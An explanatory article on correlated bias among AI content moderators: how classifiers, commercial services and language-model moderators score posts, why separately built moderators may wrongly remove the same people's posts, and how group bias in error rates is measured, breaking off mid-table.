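# Correlated bias among AI content moderators

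## What does it mean for AI moderators to share a bias?

Online platforms now leave much of their content moderation to AI moderators, models that score or classify users' posts so that a platform can remove them, show them to fewer people or leave them up. Many of these models were trained on overlapping data, and a handful of companies built most of them. They may therefore make the same mistakes about the same people, so that someone whose harmless post is removed from one site also has it removed from the next. "Correlated bias" is a loose name for this worry. It covers several things that can occur separately, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

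The worry is recent because heavy reliance on AI is recent. A July 2026 history by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, begins with spam filters, keyword blacklists and tools for recognising known illegal images. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against extremist material as "fairly recent". A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. The pandemic then reduced the number of human moderators and pushed platforms further towards automation, a shift they did not reverse. EFF also quotes a 2025 joint declaration by free-speech envoys of the United Nations and three regional bodies, who warned that AI moderation trained on biased data risks "homogenisation of expression".

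### From post to decision

An AI moderator takes in a post and returns numbers. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free service for developers, gives the example of a single frame from a war film. The model scores the frame from 0 to 1 in each of thirteen categories of harm, with higher scores meaning greater confidence. The frame gets 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and close to zero for every other category. The service flags it for violence but not for graphic violence.

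A model's score has no effect on a post until the platform chooses a threshold, the score above which it treats a post as a violation. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for comment sections, rejects any comment that scores above 0.8 for toxicity unless the site's owner changes the number. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* describes other possible actions, from labelling a post to suspending the account behind it. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic blocking decision. It also warns that it will keep upgrading the model, so developers may need to reset their thresholds.

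At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, people make the final decision when a user contests a disabled account, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). But Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that the only way to contest a wrongful ban was often through more AI. An appeal to a second model offers little protection if that model tends to fail where the first one did, which is one reason correlation between models matters even within a single company.

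Three overlapping kinds of model do the scoring. The oldest is the classifier. People label a large number of comments as toxic or acceptable, and the model learns to predict their labels. The best-known classifier is Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity alongside the main toxicity score. An early page from Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective, advised against using it for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026; Jigsaw's *Perspective API* cites falling demand for a standalone tool.

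A commercial moderation service lets a platform send posts to a vendor's model and get scores back, without access to the model itself. Perspective is also such a service, and the OpenAI model is also a trained classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes training data that combine public web text, material from users, expert labels and synthetic examples. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may score a sentence differently depending on the demographic group it names. To reduce this problem, its staff wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the slot with either a real group or a blanket, so that the model would learn to distinguish insults to people from remarks about objects.

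The newest kind of AI moderator is a general language model that receives the platform's written rule along with a post and judges whether the post breaks it. The platform can change the rule by editing the text, whereas a classifier would need new labels. Platforms can also train the language model further on past decisions, which makes it more like the classifiers it replaced.

All three kinds can over-moderate, which means acting on posts that the rules allow, or under-moderate, which means leaving up posts that the rules forbid. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the moderator acts on, and the false negative rate is the share of forbidden posts that it leaves up. Discourse, which makes forum software, gives an example of over-moderation: at default settings, Perspective's standard toxicity model flags a message in which one friend tells another, with a swear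 word, that he loves him. With a higher threshold, the model would not flag that message, but it would also miss more real abuse.

Platforms usually publish neither rate. According to Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025, quoted by Social Media Today, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, and less than 0.1% of all content was removed in error. The percentages of correct removals measure precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rules, rather than the share of permitted posts that were wrongly removed. Platform-wide totals can also hide a high error rate for a small group. If posts about a small minority make up one in a thousand of all posts, and the platform wrongly removes a fifth of them, the overall share of content removed in error rises by only 0.02 percentage points.

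### Shared bias, correlated error and convergent decisions

In that example the moderator has a group bias, meaning a difference in its error rates between groups. The group may be the people a post is about (the target group) or the people who wrote it (the speaker group). Once there are several moderators, three terms become necessary:

- **Shared bias** is group bias that runs in the same direction in several moderators.
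- **Correlated error** means that several moderators are wrong about the same individual posts more often than a stated baseline predicts.
- A **convergent decision** is the same action taken on the same post by several moderators, whether right or wrong.

Two moderators can share a bias without making any of the same errors. Suppose both review the same 200 permitted posts, 100 about Muslims and 100 about other subjects, and each wrongly removes 20 from the first group and 5 from the second. One tends to remove posts that quote abuse in order to answer it, the other tends to remove posts that reclaim a slur, and they never remove the same post. They therefore disagree about 50 of the 200 posts, and a Muslim user who loses a post on one site can put it up on the other.

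Now suppose both moderators wrongly remove the same ten posts, five from each group's hundred, all of them friendly messages with a swear word. Neither moderator has a group bias on these posts, yet their errors coincide perfectly. If both sites follow the same rules and can only keep or remove a post, two moderators that are wrong about the same post must have made the same decision, because only one wrong decision is possible. If the sites have more actions to choose from, both moderators can be wrong about a post and still treat it differently. For example, one site may hide the message behind a warning while the other deletes it and suspends its author.

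Moderators commonly reach the same decisions without making an error. *Algorithmic content moderation*, by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, lists hash-matching among the automated systems that platforms use. The software computes a fingerprint of an upload and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known material. Platforms that consult the same list of child abuse images will correctly remove the same images. Agreement can also be high because moderators remove few posts. If two moderators each remove 1% of posts, they agree about at least 98% of them, even if their ideas of what counts as hateful have nothing in common.

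Two models can share a flaw without producing the same wrong decision, because sites set different thresholds for removing content. If two models both give a harmless joke a toxicity score of 0.75, a site with a threshold of 0.7 removes the joke and a site with a threshold of 0.8 keeps it. Both models misjudged the joke in the same way, but someone would have to compare their scores, not just the sites' decisions, to see this.

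Real services show shared bias. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All five under-moderated implicit hate speech (hostility in coded language, without slurs), especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also over-moderated counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. These findings concern groups and types of speech. On their own, they are compatible with the case of the 200 posts, where the moderators shared a bias but never made an error on the same post. Testing for correlated error therefore requires comparing the services' decisions post by post.

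### Five platforms, one error rate

How much can correlation matter if every moderator's accuracy stays fixed? Suppose five platforms each wrongly remove 10% of permitted posts. (That is far above Meta's figure for all content, and is better imagined as the rate on some difficult class of posts, such as counter-speech.)

If the errors are independent, the chance that all five moderators remove a given permitted post is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 0.001%. The chance that all five leave it up is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, so about 41% of permitted posts are removed by at least one moderator. If the errors are identical, all five moderators remove the same 10% of permitted posts and leave up the rest. In a middle case, all five remove the same 5% of permitted posts, and each errs independently on the remaining 95% at a rate of about 5.3%, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. For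 100,000 permitted posts, the three cases give the following results.

| Platforms that wrongly remove the post | Independent errors | Half of each platform's errors shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 | 72,497 | 90,000 |
| One | 32,805 | 20,138 | 0 |
| Two | 7,290 | 2,238 | 0 |
| Three | 810 | 124 | 0 |
| Four | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Every column contains about 50,000 wrongful removals, an average of half a removal per post. An audit of any single platform would find the same 10% error rate in all three worlds. Independent errors remove many posts from at least one platform, but nearly all of those posts stay up on another. When the errors are identical, most posts are never wrongly removed, but the rest disappear from every platform. Which outcome is worse is a moral question.

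The simplest measure of correlation comes straight out of the table. Call the share of posts that all the moderators get wrong the joint error rate, J, and the moderators' individual error rates e₁, e₂ and so on up to eₙ. Then:

R = J ÷ (e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ)

The ratio's denominator is the product of the moderators' individual error rates, which is how often they would err together under the null model that their errors are independent. A ratio of 1 matches that model. A ratio above 1 means they err on the same posts more often than expected, and a ratio below 1 means they do so less often. For example, if one moderator errs on 10% of posts and another on 20%, both would err on 2% of posts if their errors were independent. If both actually err on 6%, the ratio is 3.

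The ratio's maximum depends on how many moderators there are and how often they err, so a higher ratio does not necessarily mean that the moderators' errors are more alike. If the five platforms made identical errors, the ratio would be 10% divided by 0.001%, or 10,000. Two moderators with identical errors would reach only 10 at the same 10% error rate, and 100 at a 1% error rate. The ratio is also unreliable in small samples. In a test of 5,000 permitted posts, a single post that all five platforms removed would put the ratio at 20.

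Shared bias alone can also raise the ratio. The moderators in the earlier example wrongly remove 20% of permitted posts about Muslims and 5% of the others. If their errors are independent within each group, the ratio is 1 in each. When the two groups are pooled in equal numbers, each moderator's error rate is 12.5%, so if their errors were independent across the pool, both would err on about 1.6% of posts. They actually both err on 2.1%, a ratio of 1.36, although the only link between them is that both are harsher on one group. More refined measures of correlation try to separate such effects.

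### How much AI already decides

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors, who had supplied many of its human reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company had built the new tools on large language models. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta said people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as reports to the police. However, solicitation and scams are an easier test than hate speech, where the same words can be an attack or a reply to one.

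By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cited the Financial Times. It also reported that Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. Meta's broader figures from the same period show that, in internal tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more actual violations.

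Some Meta employees, however, told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They described "skeleton teams" and said that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta responded by citing the 13% and 10% figures and its appeals process.

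Both accounts could be true. A model can make fewer mistakes than people on average and still do worse in a particular language, and the employees' complaints don't include an error rate to compare. The average is even less useful for judging correlation. For every 100 posts that human reviewers get wrong, the models get 87 wrong. The human mistakes come from a large workforce whose members have different habits and blind spots, while the 87 may come from one model, which is likely to repeat each mistake on every similar post, across both Facebook and Instagram if they run it with the same settings.

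Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to move to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The training material includes past decisions by Meta's human reviewers, so changing the model would not necessarily remove the errors those reviewers tended to make.

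## Why would separately built moderators make the same mistakes?

Moderators from different companies can pick up the same errors from common sources, just as Meta's new model can pick up old errors from its reviewers' decisions. They may have learned from the same comments, or from comments labelled by the same sort of people. One moderator may have learned from another's scores. Both may be built on the same pretrained language model or follow the same definition of abuse. Or two platforms may use the same vendor. Researchers have tested some of these six routes with careful experiments and others hardly at all.

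### Training data

A classifier learns which words tend to appear in comments that people labelled toxic, and people who write abuse often name the group they are abusing. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, used this to explain why early toxicity models at Jigsaw gave a high score to "I am a gay man". The training data were 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%). A model that treats the word itself as a sign of abuse is right more often than wrong on data like these.

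To test whether the imbalance was the cause, the researchers trained three versions of the same neural network, ten times each. The baseline version was trained on only the original comments. The balanced version was also trained on 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them harmless, that contained the identity words with the worst imbalance. The control version was given 4,620 random article passages instead, to test whether extra data alone made a difference.

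The test consisted of 77,000 template sentences, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything", with many other identity words in place of "gay". For each word, the researchers took the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total was 74.13 for the baseline, 52.94 for the balanced version and 77.72 for the control. The balanced and control versions differed only in which passages they received, so the imbalance must have caused part of the bias. But just over 70% of the baseline total remained after balancing, so either the fix was incomplete or something else also contributed.

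A developer who collects entirely different comments will get the same imbalance if those commenters also mention gay people mostly to insult them. The skew comes from how people write, so collecting data independently doesn't remove it. In the 2025 audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues found that the services still frequently relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The researchers could only send queries and read the answers, so they couldn't tell whether training data were the reason.

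When developers use exactly the same dataset, their models also share its chance flaws. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives the example of a rare group that is missing from the sample by chance. No model trained on that sample has any evidence about the group, so all of them may get its members wrong. Suppose that one post in 1,000 comes from such a group and that a dataset contains 1,000 posts. The chance that it contains none of the group's posts is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If five developers share the dataset, this is also the chance that all five models lack an example. If each developer collects its own 1,000 posts, that chance falls to 0.7%.

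Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by gaps in the training data from errors caused by randomness in the training process. A second training run on the same data may get right what the first got wrong by chance, but any gap in the data remains, and in general only more data can close it.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Bommasani and colleagues, tested the effect of shared data directly by training groups of models on credit, census and law-school records. The models in a group either all learned from the same records or each learned from a separate portion. For each arrangement, the researchers calculated the ratio of actual to expected joint errors. Sharing data raised this ratio for all three kinds of record, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. The paper presents these results as charts, so the direction of the effect is clearer than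 its size. Loan records are very different from posts, but this is the most direct experimental evidence that common training data make models fail the same people.

### Labels

Collecting new data won't help much if the people who label it have the same habits. Annotators usually see a post on its own, without knowing who wrote it or for whom. In African American English, a dialect common among but not unique to black Americans, some words that outsiders read as insults, including reclaimed slurs, have everyday uses.

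Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets. The more a tweet's wording resembled African American English, the more likely annotators were to label it "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35). The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first marked as offensive 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that annotators had accepted, against 9.0% of the accepted tweets in white-aligned English. The second marked as abusive 26.0% of the accepted tweets in African American English and 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

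The correlation might exist because the tweets really were more offensive, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on the annotators. They asked separate groups of workers to rate 1,351 tweets, told one group each tweet's likely dialect, and encouraged another to consider the author's likely race. Workers said whether each tweet could offend anyone, and the researchers scored no as 0, maybe as 0.5 and yes as 1. For tweets in African American English, the average fell from 0.55 without the extra information to 0.44 with either kind. Encouraging workers to consider race also lowered the average for whether the tweet offended the workers themselves, from 0.33 to 0.25. So what annotators know about a speaker changes the labels they give. A moderator trained on the revised labels might make fewer errors, but the experiment did not test this.

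In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber looked for the same pattern in five datasets. They trained the same simple kind of classifier on each dataset, then ran the classifiers on tweets from users whose language a statistical model had associated with mostly black or mostly white neighbourhoods. The table shows one label from each dataset and the share of tweets that received it.

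| How the dataset's makers chose tweets | Who labelled them | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 terms they considered hateful | The makers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| The same collection, partly the same tweets | Feminist and anti-racist activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Terms from Hatebase, a list of hate-speech words | Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
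| Ten keywords and phrases | The makers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Random tweets, plus negative ones with Hatebase terms | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

In nine of the eleven comparisons across all the datasets' labels, the classifier gave the negative label to black-aligned tweets more often. One comparison showed no difference, and one showed the reverse, on a label the classifier almost never used.

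These are flagging rates, not error rates, because nobody had checked which of the tested tweets were abusive. The two groups of users may also use insulting words at different rates. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear. The five datasets are also not fully independent. One includes part of another, two were built from the same list of words, and in all five at least some of the tweets were found by keyword. A search for slurs finds many casual uses by black speakers, and some of those are then labelled negatively. That may be why activists and crowdworkers, who presumably have different ideas about race, produced datasets biased in the same direction. The result is good evidence of shared bias, but the researchers did not count how often the five classifiers flagged the same tweet.

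Labels can push moderators towards leniency too. The Hateful Memes dataset, a standard test for models that read images and text together, labels each meme only as hateful or not. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) gave 2,030 of its memes two labels, one for a rude tone and one for intolerance, meaning content that attacks a group or pluralism. They found that 13% of the memes were rude but not intolerant, and 6% were intolerant but polite.

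Herrmann and colleagues then trained two open models, LLaVA and Qwen, with the old and new labels. With the old label, both heavily under-moderated. LLaVA's false negative rate exceeded its false positive rate by 74 percentage points, and Qwen's by 54. With the finer labels, the gaps narrowed to 42 and 28 points, but both models still missed harmful memes at a higher rate than they wrongly flagged harmless ones. Two differently built models thus erred in the same direction under the same labels, and both became less lopsided when the labels changed.

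### One moderator's scores as another's lessons

Paying people to label posts is expensive, so a developer may use an existing moderator's scores instead. The new model then learns the old one's mistakes as if they were correct answers. A developer can also use the scores to filter a language model's training text or to choose the best of several finished models.

Perspective has played all three roles. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it, and found 29 that used its scores to remove supposedly toxic text from training data and 61 that used them to evaluate language models. Its quirks affected this work too. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that its documentation did not mention, so anyone who filtered long documents without splitting them would have kept pages that turned abusive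 later on. Filters can also remove harmless text. If a filter throws out friendly uses of a reclaimed slur, the next model has fewer chances to learn that such uses exist.

Grading can spread errors more subtly, by rewarding models that agree with the grader. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark that compares language models on many tasks, used Perspective to measure how toxic their output was. It used Perspective instead of newer and possibly better tools because other researchers had tested it thoroughly and its limits were well known. That choice is sensible for one benchmark, but when many developers improve their models against the same grader, they all have an incentive to match its errors.

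A change to the grader can alter many results. After Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing a new version, researchers rescored a popular set of test prompts. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, according to Hartmann and colleagues' review. The new scores also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the benchmark's toxicity test, though the models had not changed.

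*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. The inflation was especially large for some models from the judge's own company. Judges also marked down better models on questions that the judge got wrong and those models got right. A platform that used a language model to choose its next moderator could therefore pick the candidate whose errors best matched the judge's. But exam questions have clearer answers than disputes about hate speech, and the review of Perspective documents how often researchers borrowed its scores without measuring how many errors passed from one model to the next.

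### Base models

Most new moderators start as a pretrained model, which has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Developers then adapt it to moderation with a much smaller set of labelled posts. If the pretraining text included little of a dialect or used a word mostly as a slur, every moderator built on that model starts with the same weakness.

Outsiders often can't tell which moderators have a common base. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) describes Perspective's model as a small network trained to imitate a larger multilingual one based on Google's BERT language model. Most of the other vendors in the 2025 audit did not disclose what type of model they used. Open-weight classifiers, which anyone can download and run, are easier to trace. Meta built Llama Guard from its Llama models, Google built ShieldGemma from Gemma, and OpenAI built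 gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss. Two platforms that adapt Llama Guard to their own rules therefore share a base even if they have no labels in common.

The experiments in *Picking on the Same Person* gave mixed results on how much sharing a base model matters. For both images and language, the amount of joint failure depended on how the researchers had adapted the base model to each task. With images, the models trained without a pretrained base failed together most, possibly because a good base model removes mistakes that weaker models would all have made.

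Only one of the four language datasets, HateSpeech18, consists of posts labelled for hate speech. The other three have nothing to do with moderation, and the researchers compared how the models treated gender groups across the four tasks. They did not have several hate-speech models judge the same posts, so the experiment can't show whether a common base makes moderators misjudge the same ones.

Kim and colleagues studied many more models but didn't vary what the models had in common. One of their datasets contained 349 language models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and another contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% in the larger group of models, compared with 13% for random choices among the wrong options. In the smaller group,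 it was 60%, compared with 33%.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate which features of a pair were associated with more agreement. In the group of 349, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points and having the same base architecture added 7.6, other things being equal. In the smaller group, having the same developer added only 2.2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers about 5 points more often in the larger group and 13.5 points more often in the smaller one.

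More accurate models also made more correlated errors in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The estimated effect of sharing a developer was too uncertain in that dataset to distinguish from zero. Buying from two companies may therefore provide less variety than it seems to, particularly if both sell highly accurate models. For example, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

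One possible reason better models fail more alike is that their developers are converging on similar data and methods. Another is that good models fail mostly on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, where any competent model would choose the same answer. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations.

The measure is also hard to apply to keep-or-remove decisions, because two moderators that are both wrong have automatically made the same choice. For these decisions, it matters how often both are wrong. The finding about accuracy is therefore a reason to check whether better moderators share more errors, but it doesn't prove that they do.

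### Definitions and benchmarks

Two teams with different data, annotators and base models can still teach their moderators the same idea of abuse. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out in their review that Jigsaw's instructions to annotators were broader, since either rudeness or the likelihood of driving people away was enough. A blunt comment that drove nobody away could therefore count as toxic.

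Other researchers then built on the same scheme. Of the 241 papers in the review, 83 treated Perspective mainly as a system to test or a baseline for comparison. When their benchmarks measured toxicity, the labels usually came from the scheme behind Perspective's training data. A high score on such a benchmark shows that a moderator follows the scheme, but not that the scheme is good. Two moderators can therefore both score well while having the same flaw as the benchmark.

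A poor fit can cause many errors. The review cites a comparison of Perspective's scores with human judgements of political incivility in tweets from members of Congress. Even at the best threshold, Perspective's F1 score was only 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are violations with the share of violations that the moderator catches, and its maximum is 1.) This result covers only one tool and one definition, but any moderator that learned the same idea of toxicity might fail on political speech in similar ways.

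Moderators that learned the same definition of abuse make correlated errors when that definition departs from the rules of several platforms in the same way. Otherwise, the same decision can be correct on one platform and wrong on another. Suppose two moderators treat all swearing as abuse, but one works for a news site that bans swearing and the other for a gaming forum that allows it between friends. Both will remove a friendly message that contains swearing, but only the forum's moderator will have made an error.

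Herrmann and colleagues' work on memes is the best experimental evidence on both definitions and labels, because they varied what annotators looked for as well as who the annotators were. But it covers two models and one dataset, and doesn't show how far definitions explain moderators' errors on live platforms.

### Suppliers

If two platforms send the same text to the same version of a service, they will usually get the same score, and if they also use the same threshold, they will make the same mistakes. Perspective, for example, scored short texts without their surrounding conversation, so a reply that quoted an insult to condemn it would get the same score on every site.

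Nobody outside the vendors knows how many posts this affects. Perspective was free, fast and backed by Google, and its customers included the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb, which runs comment sections. Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective received 500 million requests a day. That is the most informative public figure for any of these services, but it is more than five years old, and it is a count of requests, not of distinct posts or the decisions platforms based on them.

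Those customers have to move because Perspective is closing. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for new access or larger quotas after February 2026, and it offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Discourse staff recommend that forum owners switch to general language models through the company's AI plugin. Vettly, a smaller vendor, advertises a replacement in *Perspective API shutting down in 2026*, and the free option it promotes runs on OpenAI's service. A site owner could leave Perspective for Vettly's free option and end up with the same model as a site that went straight to OpenAI. OpenAI's moderation service also screened hate speech for ChatGPT at the time of the 2025 audit, so its mistakes could reach well beyond comment sections.

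Microsoft is also replacing its service, Azure Content Moderator, with Azure AI Content Safety. It deprecated the old service in February 2024 and will retire it on 15 March 2027. The old service gave yes-or-no classifications and its AI classifiers worked only in English, whereas the new one handles several languages and rates the severity of hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* describes the new service as building on the old one with newer language and vision models. Customers who switch will probably see some errors disappear and new ones appear, and those who use the same settings will see the same changes.

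The public evidence is too limited to show that a few companies decide what most people can post. Meta has its own models, so its posts need not pass through an outside service. No public figures show how many platforms use the moderation services of OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, or what share of the world's posts each service scores. The use of open-weight classifiers is even harder to measure, because download counts don't show how many posts each model judges. It is also unclear whether the end of Perspective will concentrate the market or spread Perspective's customers across more models.

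Employers that screen job applicants with the same vendor's algorithms are an example of reliance on a common supplier. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. It found that 25.87% of applications from black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the outcomes put their group at a disadvantage by the standards of US employment-discrimination rules. One vendor's systems can therefore be part of unequal outcomes on a very large scale. But the percentages don't show how much of the inequality comes from the employers' reliance on the same vendor, since the same employers might have produced similar disparities with different ones.

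### Which routes have the strongest evidence?

A common supplier is the explanation that needs the least proof, because the platforms are then using the same model. It is uncertain how many platforms do this and which settings they use.

Training data come next, with two kinds of causal evidence. Dixon and colleagues reduced a moderator's bias by changing its training data. *Picking on the Same Person* varied whether models shared data and found more joint failures when they did. The evidence on labels is nearly as good. Sap and colleagues showed that information about the speaker changes annotators' judgements, and the five datasets of tweets suggest that the resulting bias is widespread, although keyword searches may account for some of it. Definitions rank a little lower because the only relevant experiment covers two models.

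The evidence that shared base models cause shared errors is weaker. Experiments found no consistent effect, and although Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture tend to make the same errors, this is only a correlation, measured on exam questions. The evidence that moderators inherit errors from one another's scores is the weakest. The mechanism is simple, and developers have had many opportunities to train one moderator on another's scores, but any estimate of the effect on moderation is a guess.

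The causal experiments don't directly show that sharing data makes content moderators fail on the same posts. The experiments on toxic comments and hateful memes measured each model's errors separately. The experiment that found more joint failures when models shared data used credit, census and law-school records rather than moderation data.

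## How is a moderator's bias across groups measured?

Anyone who measures a moderator's bias across groups must first choose whether to compare the groups that posts target or the groups that speakers belong to. Suppose a moderator relies mainly on slurs. It removes a gay man's joke to his friends because the joke contains a reclaimed slur, but it leaves up a stranger's abuse of gay men because the abuse is in coded language. The first error harms gay people as speakers, and the second harms them as targets. A test for only one of these errors would miss the other, and might lead the platform to move its threshold in a way that makes the missed error more common.

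The target group is usually easier to identify, because posts tend to name it. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers marked which groups 450,000 online comments referred to. People can recognise phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity words would miss. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tagged several datasets automatically with terms from Wikipedia, and checked the method against the crowdworkers' tags. The two agreed on at least 93% of comments for every group. Agreement was 99.8% for straight people, but a program that never used that tag would have agreed with the crowdworkers on 99.7% of comments, because only 1,428 of the 445,293 were about straight people.

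Proebsting and colleagues also merged small groups into larger ones, such as "non-Christian", to have enough posts for each. Opposite errors on the smaller groups can then cancel out. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, found that classifiers trained on hate against some groups had trouble recognising hate against others, so a good average for a merged group may hide a poor result for one of the smaller groups in it.

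### Error rates

The simplest measures compare error rates. Here is an invented test of one moderator:

| | Posts naming the group | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted posts | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 120 (12%) | 400 (4%) |
| Forbidden posts | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly left up | 60 (30%) | 150 (15%) |

An auditor can report the difference between the two false positive rates or their ratio:

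False positive gap = 12% − 4% = 8 percentage points

False positive ratio = 12% ÷ 4% = 3

The same calculations for false negatives give a gap of 15 points and a ratio of 2. This moderator therefore both over-moderates and under-moderates posts about the same group.

Two moderators can have the same ratio but different gaps. If another moderator wrongly removes 0.3% of permitted posts about the group and 0.1% of the others, its ratio is also 3, but its gap is only 0.2 percentage points. Proebsting and colleagues prefer ratios because they reveal disparities between small rates and allow comparisons between services with different overall error rates. The gap is closer to what users experience. Out of every 1,000 permitted posts, the first moderator wrongly removes 80 more when the posts are about the group, and the second removes two more.

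Their ratio also has a different denominator, the false positive rate for the whole dataset. In the table that rate is 520 out of 11,000, or 4.7%, which gives a ratio of 2.5. If half of the permitted posts named the group, the overall rate would be 8% and the ratio would fall to 1.5, although the moderator had not changed. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) lists Dixon and colleagues' sum of gaps, Σ |FPR − FPR of word w|, as the "false positive equality difference". This sum also depends on the test, because it tends to grow with the number of identity words tested.

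Small samples also make error rates imprecise. If a moderator removes 120 of 1,000 permitted posts, its error rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 14%. If it removes 6 of 50, the rate is the same, but the interval is about 6% to 24%.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defined a standard called equalised odds, which covers both kinds of error. A moderator meets it if the chance of removal is the same for both groups among permitted posts, and also among forbidden posts:

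P(removed | permitted, group) = P(removed | permitted, others)

P(removed | forbidden, group) = P(removed | forbidden, others)

The moderator in the table fails on both counts, with 12% against 4% for permitted posts and 70% against 85% for forbidden ones.

### Measures that don't depend on a threshold

The score above which a moderator removes posts can create or hide a gap in false positive rates. Suppose permitted posts about a group have scores spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, and other permitted posts have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.65, the moderator removes none of them, so there is no gap. At 0.5, it removes 25% of the permitted posts about the group and none of the others. At 0.3, it removes 75% and 25%, a gap of 50 percentage points. Two platforms using this model at different thresholds could therefore both report accurate results, with one finding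 bias and the other finding none.

Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed measures that use the scores themselves, based on the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of abusive posts a moderator catches against the share of permitted posts it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen abusive post scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

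Consider eight posts with these scores:

| | Permitted posts | Abusive posts |
|---|---|---|
| About the group | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
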